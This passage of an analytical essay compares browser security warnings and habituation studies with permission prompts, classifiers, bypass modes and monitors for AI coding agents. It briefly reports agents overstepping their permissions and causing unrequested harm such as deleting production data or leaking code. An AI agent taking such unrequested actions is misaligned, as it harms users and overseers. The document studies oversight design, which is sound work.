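The redesign did not teach people much about the danger. Felt and colleagues ran short surveys, with 7,537 responses, comparing the new text with the text from four browsers. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked malware or a hacker reading their email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old text but no better than chance. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored a warning on a bank's website. Only 18% correctly picked bank statements, the same as before. Most thought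 everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

The new layout hid the link for proceeding to the site and highlighted the safe button at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate users who were persuaded to turn back from any who turned back because they couldn't find the link. Felt and colleagues worried about this and watched Chrome's help forum, where they saw no complaints from people who couldn't find it. But they could not count users who opened the page in another browser.

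A permission prompt for an agent could use the same visual tricks to make people refuse more often. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how many of the refused actions were dangerous.

### When is a dismissal a mistake?

The click-through rate for certificate warnings does not show whether users were right to dismiss them, because browser statistics record a dismissal the same way whether the warning was a false alarm or an attacker was present. Dismissing a false alarm is the right decision, since turning back would keep the user from a harmless site, but dismissing a warning when an attacker is present could expose a password.

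Nobody knows how many certificate warnings involve a real attack. If one in 1,000 did, users who dismissed every warning about a real attack would have a click-through rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than users who heeded all of them, assuming both groups treated false alarms alike. At that rate, at most one in 250 of the extra refusals in the 25-point improvement after Chrome's redesign could have stopped an attack, and the rest would have been people turning back from harmless sites.

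Google still had reasons to want users to dismiss fewer warnings. Users could rarely identify a false alarm, and Felt and colleagues hoped that losing visitors would push site owners to fix their certificates. When people refuse an agent's harmless commands, no comparable third party will respond by making those commands look less suspicious. Under the break-even rule, every unnecessary refusal loses *c*, and a prompt that persuades people to refuse more of everything will often lose more work than it saves.

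Malware and phishing warnings are easier to interpret. Almost all of them were correct, so users who dismissed one usually did reach a dangerous site. The dismissal rates of 7% to 23% therefore come closer to measuring mistakes, though some users may have had protection that made the visit safe.

### How long to store an override

In *A Week to Remember* (2016), a Google study that tried to measure mistakes indirectly, Weinberger and Felt asked how long a browser should store a user's decision to dismiss a certificate warning. If the decision expires too soon, people who use a faulty site every day must keep dismissing the same false alarm and may stop taking any warning seriously. If it never expires, someone who dismisses a warning during a real attack may get no second chance to notice the attack.

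Chrome had been storing these exceptions until the user closed the browser, a policy its engineers chose largely because it was easy to program. A session could last from five minutes to a month, with an average of slightly under a day. Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six groups to compare this policy with five fixed periods, ranging from one day to three months. They let the experiment run for three months before using any data, so that even the longest exceptions had time to expire. Then they recorded 1.6 million warnings over 28 days.

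Weinberger and Felt judged each policy by its adherence rate and by what they called the regret rate. When someone dismisses a warning, the same warning can appear again after the exception expires. The regret rate is the share of these repeat warnings at which people turned back. Weinberger and Felt treated this change of mind as a sign that the earlier decision had been a mistake.

| How long Chrome stored the exception | Adherence rate | Regret rate |
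|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56.35% | 15.98% |
| One day | 62.96% | 15.67% |
| Three days | 66.82% | 17.35% |
| One week | 69.88% | 20.59% |
| One month | 74.38% | 25.56% |
| Three months | 75.28% | 25.86% |

Longer storage raised adherence, but beyond a day it also raised regret. Weinberger and Felt chose to accept up to five points more regret than under the old policy. Of the periods within that limit, one week was the longest, at 4.61 points, and gave the highest adherence. They acknowledged that the limit was a judgement and that another company might reasonably choose three months.

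The new policy had other safeguards against lasting mistakes. If Chrome later received a valid certificate from the site, it deleted the exception, since the earlier problem might have been an attacker on a café's Wi-Fi. Users could also delete exceptions by clearing their browsing history, or revoke one with a new button. Chrome adopted the one-week policy in September 2015. Across 9.3 million warnings after the launch, adherence was 71.79% and regret was 18.20%, both slightly better than in the experiment.

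Much of the rise in adherence could have happened without anyone becoming more careful. Under the old policy, users heeded 56 of every 100 warnings. If one-week storage removed 25 repeat warnings, of which users would have heeded four (in line with the old regret rate), they would heed 52 of the remaining 75, or 69%, which is within a point of the measured rate. The same arithmetic applies in Akhawe and Felt's example of the user with two faulty sites, and it helps explain why Chrome had looked so much worse than Firefox.

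Sparing people 25 pointless interruptions is a benefit in itself. Weinberger and Felt also hoped that the remaining warnings would become more credible, because psychologists had long found that each false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next. The overall rates cannot show whether this happened. Testing it would have required comparing how people responded to the first warning on a site they had never visited.

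The regret rate also has weaknesses. Someone who dismisses a warning during a real attack and never finds out has no reason to act differently next time. Someone who heeds a later warning may only have been distracted, as Weinberger and Felt pointed out. The storage policy also affected which users supplied the repeat warnings. Under the old policy, a person who used a faulty site every day could add an override almost daily, which lowered the regret rate. With three-month storage, the same person would add at most one during the 28 days. Part of the increase from 16% to 26% may reflect this change rather than a larger share of bad decisions.

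Each Chrome exception covered one certificate on one site. An agent's allow-rule can be far broader, so a mistaken one can allow far more damage in a week. Chrome's seven-day expiry is a poor guide for agents, but an operator could use the same method to test different expiry periods.

### A new warning for every Chrome user

Google has since added a warning that could have interrupted people far more often. HTTP, the older way of loading web pages, lacks the encryption of HTTPS, so an attacker on the network can read or alter the data sent over it. For years Chrome marked HTTP pages "Not Secure" in the address bar without stopping anyone. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) lists the label's drawbacks: people overlook it, it cannot appear during a brief redirect, and it appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

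Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. HTTPS already carried about 95% to 99% of page loads, but enough HTTP loads remained that warning about every HTTP page would have been "quite disruptive". They reduced the number of warnings in two main ways.

They exempted private sites, such as a company's intranet or the settings page of a home router. These sites generate most of the remaining HTTP traffic, and their owners have trouble getting certificates for them. The sites are also less risky, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network. On Linux, leaving out private sites raised the share of page loads using HTTPS from 84% to nearly 97%.

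Chrome also does not repeat the warning for a site that the user visits regularly. According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, a guide for website owners, the browser stores the user's decision for 15 days and restarts that period at each visit, so someone who opens the site every week may see the warning only once. The certificate policy that Weinberger and Felt tested was stricter, because even a daily visitor's exception eventually expired. Chrome's policy interrupts regular visitors less, but a mistaken decision about a site they visit often can last indefinitely.

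In a trial with a small percentage of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Google also asked companies responsible for much of the remaining HTTP traffic to switch to HTTPS before the launch. Many were using HTTP only for a redirect that nobody saw.

The change shipped slightly early. Chrome 154 came out on 22 September 2026 with the warning on by default, as the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). On 21 October Google announced that the protection now covered all users. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, quotes Google's early figures, which are better than those from the trial: nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more.

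Early press coverage was matter-of-fact. Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, wrote that Google was keeping its promise and that most users were unlikely to see the warnings. Users can turn the warnings off in the settings unless an employer has locked that option. The early figures count warnings seen and do not measure how many people dismissed them or switched them off. It may take months to learn whether people leave the feature on.

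Google kept these warnings rare without making them good at detecting attacks. The connections they flag are unencrypted, but presumably few of the interrupted visits involve an attacker. The approach relies on people putting up with a usually unnecessary warning because they seldom see it. Certificate warnings could soon test people's patience again. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) describes Google's plan for Chrome to stop trusting certificates that depend on an older type of issuer key, starting on 15 March 2027. Visitors to any site still using such a certificate will then get a full-page warning, even if nobody is attacking the site.

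Agent prompts can be far more frequent than browser warnings. At the rates in OpenAI's illustrative count, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would raise 72 prompts a day under manual approval and about two a week with the classifier. Two a week is within the range for 95% of users in Chrome's trial. At 72 a day, a developer would see more prompts in one morning than most Chrome users see HTTP warnings in six months.

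## Controlled experiments on prompts and hard blocks

Experimenters decide which prompts are dangerous, so they know which dismissals were mistakes. Browser makers can count how many warnings people dismiss, but they seldom know which dismissals were wrong. Experimenters can also measure habituation by controlling how many harmless prompts each person sees first.

### How quickly attention fades

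Attention to a warning starts to fall the second time someone sees it. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people security warnings inside a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second showing and fell further after that. The effect was large in a pilot study by the same group, where repetition accounted for about 70% of the variation that other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared of 0.7).

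The group also designed a polymorphic warning, which looks different each time it appears, for example by turning red, adding a symbol or jiggling. In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 25 people in one experiment and tracked the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers in another. In both experiments, people habituated less to the polymorphic warnings than to ordinary ones.

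*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people get used to the changes themselves when a warning's appearance keeps changing for several days. The researchers scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same and half kept changing. People's eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. With the changing warnings, the number of points fell about a third more slowly within a day and a fifth more slowly over the week, but the overnight recovery was no greater.

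Someone who barely glances at a familiar warning may still make the right decision, so the group also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Each student first passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as letting an app delete their photos or charge their credit card. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, 37% of which included a forbidden permission. At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden requests. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

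Changing the warning's design slowed the decline in correct refusals but didn't stop it. In the researchers' model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a correct refusal by about 2.7% when the design stayed the same and by 1.2% when it changed. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds with either design, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

Nothing bad happened to students who accepted a forbidden permission, so some may have decided that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues replied that students with changing warnings faced no consequences either, yet their adherence fell much less. Inattention therefore probably explains a large part of the decline, though perhaps not all of it. A developer who has approved hundreds of an agent's commands without an accident has both reasons to stop reading the prompts, since they are familiar and ignoring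 them has done no harm.

Each student saw about 71 warnings in three weeks, roughly as many as a busy agent could raise in one day under manual approval. A far smaller share of the agent's prompts would be dangerous than of the students' warnings, so the developer would get even less practice at refusing.

### Making people read the prompt

An agent's permission prompts nearly all look alike, and only the command changes. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested how well people notice such a change. They asked online workers to dismiss as many pop-ups as they could in five minutes, and 872 finished. For the first half, a status line in each pop-up showed a useless count of those already dismissed. Then the line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

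With a plain pop-up, 14% of people pressed "No" the first time they could, and 61% never did. Putting the line in yellow text on black raised the first figure to 15%. Five other designs made people wait a few seconds or do something with the line, such as swipe the mouse across it or type it out, before they could continue. With these designs, between 44% and 74% pressed "No" the first time they could, and typing worked best.

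A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied the number of harmless pop-ups people saw before a change. With the plain design, 47% of people responded to the change after one harmless pop-up, but only 21% did after 20. With the swiping design, the rates were nearly equal, at 58% and 55%, and the researchers concluded that this design resisted habituation.

A replication makes that conclusion look less secure. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) reran the experiment with the original software and got lower figures for both designs. The plain pop-up fell from 28% to 15%, and the swiping design from 55% to 37%. Swiping still beat the plain design at every stage, but it did not prevent the decline.

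Noticing a message about finishing early is also a long way from making a good security decision. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had tested that separately in 2013, by sending people to a games website that seemed to need a software update. Some saw an installation dialog naming Microsoft as the publisher, and others saw one naming "Miicr0s0ft". Four of the twelve designs give a fair idea of the results:

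| Dialog design | Installed the genuine software | Installed the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 65% | 39% |
| Animated highlight and five-second delay | 60% | 31% |
| User must type the publisher's name | 60% | 32% |

People with the plain dialog barely distinguished the two publishers. The delay halved installations of the fake and hardly affected the genuine software.

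In a second, less encouraging experiment, a game asked for permission either to store a cookie, which is harmless, or to read every file on the computer. With the plain dialog, 57% of people granted the harmless request and 51% the dangerous one. A five-second delay cut these figures to 36% and 27%, and a ten-second delay to 24% and 19%. Most of the effect came from people giving up on the game, regardless of which permission it requested. The groups that saw a delay had only about 35 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

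People who are made to read a warning may still disagree with its designer about the risk. Of the 31 people who typed out the misspelt publisher's name and then installed the software, 23 could pick out the fake name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus program would protect them. A developer could likewise read every character of a shell command and still approve it because they trust the sandbox or don't understand the command.

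Extra reading also takes time. The median person needed 37 seconds for the first swipe and under five with practice. Even after practice, swiping added three or four seconds to each pop-up. In the break-even example, adding four seconds to a ten-second prompt raises its cost from $0.20 to $0.28, which is more than even a perfect reader would save. A design like this could be worth its cost for a few risky commands, but not for every file edit.

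### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts for AI agents in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, and the vendor recorded the decision. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier.

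The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in every combination:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human reviewers like these testers are a poor backup for the classifier, since adding them as a second check would have caught only six more commands, bringing the total caught to 89.6%. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

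In the break-even example, a reader who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, saves about three cents per action, far less than the cost of a ten-second prompt. Someone who approves in a second and a half, as many Chrome users did with certificate warnings, spends about three cents of their time. Approving without much thought therefore roughly breaks even, while careful reading would have to catch far more dangerous actions than the testers did to break even.

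Testers did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The direction matches the earlier experiments, though what people had to notice was different in each:

| Experiment | Correct responses at first | Correct responses later |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, plain pop-up | 47% after one pop-up | 21% after 20 |
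| Busse and colleagues, plain pop-up | 28% after one pop-up | 15% after 20 |
| Vance and colleagues, unchanging warning | 87% at the start | 55% after three weeks |
| Anthropic, permission prompt | About 17% early in a session | About 5% after 50 or more prompts |

The last row is weaker evidence of habituation than it looks. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, not the same people over time. People who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been less careful from the start. Placing the dangerous command at random would not fully solve this if only fast clickers reached a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic does not say how it chose the placement or how many testers were in the late group.

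### Would people do better with something to lose?

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. A more serious problem is that people in a test environment may not behave as they would at work. *On the Challenges in Usable Security Lab Studies* (Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2011) repeated an earlier laboratory study of certificate warnings. Many participants ignored a warning and then said the laboratory setting was the reason, according to Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. People reasonably assume that a researcher's computer is safe. This may help explain why browser warnings had looked so much less effective in laboratory studies than in Akhawe and Felt's field study.

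Anthropic's testers had at least as much reason to feel safe, because the code was not theirs and they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. A developer with a live customer database might well read the same prompt more carefully.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked people to do online banking while the signs that it was unsafe became more and more alarming. Two-thirds of the people who were playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one-third of those using their own passwords, who had something real to lose.

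Busse and colleagues tested how financial incentives affect people's responses to pop-ups. In their main experiment, 1,236 online workers had to accept pop-ups signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole sum if they accepted a bad one. The smaller reward lowered the share of wrong clicks by 12 percentage points compared with no reward, and the larger one by 14. For comparison, practising on 20 pop-ups with the plain design raised that share by 16 points. People who lost more money at their first mistake were slightly more careful afterwards, but the relationship was weak.

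If real stakes doubled the testers' success rate, it would rise from 13.6% to about 27%. Adding Busse's 12 to 14 percentage points instead gives almost the same result. Applying one experiment's results to another is crude, and nobody knows how a 50-cent stake compares with a production outage. Still, the testers would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier, and neither experiment found an effect nearly that large.

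The study may have made the testers seem more careful than they would be in everyday work. They knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more cautious. Each also saw a dangerous command within one session, whereas a developer might work for weeks without seeing one and become much more used to approving commands.

Other features of the experiment may have made the classifier look better than it is. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the real cases in which Anthropic's own agents had overstepped. Real mistakes, such as running a sensible command on the wrong database, can be subtler. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. This matters because a tester could have scored 100% by refusing every command, but would have finished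 no work. In separate tests, Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for the classifier, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and it published the study to support a decision about that product. An outside vendor ran the sessions, which limits some kinds of bias, but not bias in choosing the commands or deciding what to report. The finding that most people approve a planted command is consistent enough with the independent experiments to accept. The size of the classifier's lead will remain less certain until a group with no commercial interest in the result repeats the test with its own choice of commands.

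### Blocks that people cannot dismiss

All these prompts leave the decision to the person reading them. A designer can instead have the system block the action, which is called a hard stop. The best-known trial of a hard stop took place in two Philadelphia teaching hospitals. It tested a block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. Doctors often override the ordinary alert about this combination, as they do most drug alerts.

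Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a nearly hard stop on ordering two interacting drugs together or to the hospitals' usual practice. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not, within ten minutes, reorder the drug that had triggered it. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the usual-practice group.

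The block changed prescribing far more than most redesigned warnings have, but the trial ended early, after about six months, because the block had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others. That is about one harmful delay for every 49 hard-stop alerts. The combination is sometimes the right treatment, and a rule based only on the names of the two drugs cannot identify those cases.

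The trial measured what clinicians ordered and was too small to show how many bleeds the hard stop had prevented. The people deciding whether to continue therefore knew about the four delays but had no count of prevented bleeds to weigh against them. Operators of AI agents likewise see the delays that oversight causes but not the harm it prevents.

A wrong block usually does less damage to a software project than to a patient. A coding agent can often try another approach, and a delayed migration is seldom an emergency. That makes hard stops easier to justify for agents, particularly for actions that are almost never right. They are harder to justify for actions like the drug combination, which are usually a mistake but occasionally necessary, because the person being blocked may know relevant facts that the rule doesn't account for.

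In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses hard stops for a few kinds of action, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, which the classifier will not approve even if the user asks. A user who needs the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Leaving auto mode can weaken the check on everything else the agent does, and the user may forget to switch back. Running the command by hand leaves the classifier in place. It also resembles the typing design that worked best in Bravo-Lillo's pop-up experiment, except that the experiment disabled pasting, while a developer can copy the command from the screen.

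## What usage data show about people who run AI agents

The testers in Anthropic's experiment were not risking anything of their own. Usage records cover developers working on real projects. Like browser statistics, these records show how often people approve, exempt or skip a prompt, but they seldom show whether those decisions were right.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing, or the two counts may cover different groups of users. Wider use of allow-rules should, if anything, have lowered the approval rate, because these rules remove prompts that users would nearly always have approved.

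Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. It points out that users are much more demanding about plans, which Claude can present before it starts work, rejecting 39% of them. But a plan contains many decisions. Someone who objected to 3% of individual steps would object to something in 39% of plans if each plan had 16 unrelated steps. Sending back a plan is also an easy way to refine it, since no work has started.

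Many refusals probably have little to do with danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns a dangerous action, users reject 300 times as many prompts as they need to for safety. The approval rate can therefore rise because agents follow instructions better, even if users pay no more attention to dangerous commands than before.

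### Allow-rules and bypass mode

Changes to settings are clearer evidence of weaker checks than approval rates, because a user has to make them deliberately. Anthropic published three figures, which describe Claude Code users around June 2026:

| Sign of a weaker check | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
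| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

Many of the allow-rules were very broad. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for users who allowed any shell command and another 43% for users who allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive. These appear to be shares of all active command-line users, which would mean that almost everyone who had written a rule had exempted practically everything. If they are shares of only the users who had written rules, about a quarter of all users had exempted that much.

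For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public software projects who had agreed to share their logs. The agents averaged about 110 actions per session, and more than 45% of those actions were shell commands. Approving every shell command by hand could mean about 50 decisions in an average session, although Claude Code runs some harmless ones without asking.

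The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of that growth comes from the way Anthropic counts. A rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it, so a person who wrote one in March still counts in June. The 62% figure also includes people who used bypass mode only once and people who clicked "don't ask again", which may exempt only one kind of command. The 25% figure is a better guide to current habits, but a small number of heavy users could account for much of it.

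None of the figures shows where the agents were running. Bypass mode can be sensible on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and has no connection to live systems, because the agent can do little harm there. If a dangerous action in the break-even example cost $50 instead of $5,000, the classifier would save about a fifth of a cent per action, far less than the eight cents it costs in wrong blocks. Bypass mode is much riskier on a laptop that can reach the production database, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were of each kind.

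An allow-rule also does less damage if the developer who wrote it had already stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. If a developer reads prompts that carelessly, the check was already stopping few dangerous commands, so the allow-rule mostly saves clicks.

Auto mode suspends the broadest of a user's old permission rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who leaves auto mode to review a delicate job by hand may reactivate a forgotten rule that lets any Python command run without a prompt.

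### How habits change with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with experience of roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

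Interrupting an agent is a poor substitute for checking its actions before they run. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong design, but a command that deletes a database table may finish before anyone reads it. The increase in interruptions may exaggerate how closely experienced users watch. One reason is that a user who approves every action can redirect the agent by refusing one, without needing to interrupt. Another is that users have more time to interrupt an agent that works for longer at a stretch.

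The comparison between new and experienced users also has a selection problem. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study's text, says that the figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. These users may have been keener on automation from the start, so experience could explain only part of the difference. Anthropic added that some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences, since the default settings required them to approve each action.

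Anthropic also suggested that users gradually come to trust the agent. For ordinary accidents, a heavy user's trust may be reasonable. At 110 actions per session, 750 sessions come to more than 80,000 actions. In the break-even example, an operator needed about that many actions without an accident to be confident in dropping the classifier. However, few users will have let every action run unchecked, and even a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of very rare disasters.

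### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In Claude Code sessions, which supplied about 69% of the data, the rate was stable over time and varied little with how much of the code the agent wrote. Meanwhile, sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the code grew from under 20% of the total in February to more than half, so people were delegating more without interrupting less. Developers also pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Nearly all of this supervision came after the agent had acted.

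Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. Developers who checked the exact changes line by line were an exception. They were less likely to skip close review of several of the riskiest types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Even so, a company can't assume that its most conscientious code reviewers also read their permission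 prompts.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed to adjust for this because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

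People who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had trouble working out how an accident happened.

The survey depends on honest and careful answers. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding 251 of the rest because people had finished too quickly. The respondents were volunteers, and "without close review" can mean anything from a quick glance to no review at all. The survey is better evidence that careless approval is common than of its exact rate.

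It also suggests that supervision depends heavily on who is supervising. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. Shukla (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 software engineers who were frustrated with setting an agent's autonomy and whose preferences shifted over time. A permission setting that suits a developer one month may not suit them the next, and they may forget to change it.

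OpenAI has published less about its users. Trębacz and colleagues report that by April 2026, automatic review accounted for most of the text that the company's own staff processed with the Codex desktop app, and its share was growing. Many staff were evidently willing to leave this check on, although they are an unusual group of users. The researchers also report that the automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of requests. This can't be compared with the 97% of prompts that Claude Code users approve, because those decisions are made by people. They don't report how many people use Full Access or how large the "sizable minority" who had exempted every Python command was.

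Neither independent study reports how often users of Cursor or GitHub Copilot in particular approve actions or switch off checks. Baumann and colleagues' data include sessions with both products, but their paper doesn't give these figures. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 59% used Copilot's agent mode, but most people used several agents and the results aren't separated by product. Anthropic's figures on settings may therefore be typical of coding agents or specific to Claude Code.

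### Do people do better with the classifier?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged for review by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

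Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These percentages don't give the risk of an ordinary session, because Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 100,000 would be seriously harmful. Auto mode's apparent advantage would then disappear.

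Users also choose the mode to suit the job. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks every action by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes. If many people follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and manual approval will look worse than it is. But Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions as a result, they also contain more opportunities for harm, which would make auto mode look worse.

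Allow-rules complicate the comparison further. Anthropic doesn't say that it excluded manual sessions in which a broad rule was active. Some of the harm in those sessions may have come from commands that never raised a prompt, so the comparison may be a poor measure of how well people judge the prompts they do see. It is more useful for judging whether auto mode is safer than manual mode as people use it, and on that question its result agrees with the experiment on testers. The comparison doesn't cover bypass mode, although a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

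Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests for auto mode users is harder to interpret. The most productive developers may have adopted the mode first, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared these users with others or with their own earlier work. A before-and-after comparison would include growth unrelated to auto mode. If output grew at the yearly rate of 51% that Adams and colleagues found at Meta, it would rise by about 19% in five months without any change in permissions.

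Gusto found in its own analysis that the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false positives could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's tests, it will block at least one in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions. It is more encouraging that engineers kept using auto mode despite the blocks. One engineer, who had wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks, said the classifier's rare interventions made sense. However, Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their experience can't be used to estimate how many other customers gave up on auto mode.

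### Agents inside the laboratories

AI companies have unusually good information about what their agents can do wrong, and their own staff use the agents heavily. Their publications describe some checks that block an action before it runs, and others that can only raise an alert afterwards:

| Company | Before the action takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A mandatory sandbox, limits on network access, rules for specific commands, and automatic review of requests to leave the sandbox | Logs of what the agent did, which an AI system examines when a security tool raises an alert |
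| Anthropic | Sandboxes or auto mode's classifier for the most autonomous uses, and automated review of infrastructure code before it merges | Automated monitors that read samples of agents' activity and pass suspicious cases to people |

OpenAI lets its employees' agents reach expected websites, blocks some others and requires approval before they contact unfamiliar ones. The agents can run common harmless commands outside the sandbox without an approval prompt. When a security tool flags suspicious behavior by an agent, an AI system reads the original request, the approvals and the results, and the security team decides whether the event was a mistake or something worse. This review can shorten an investigation, but it starts only after the agent has acted. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often its network limits block or interrupt people and where those limits need adjusting.

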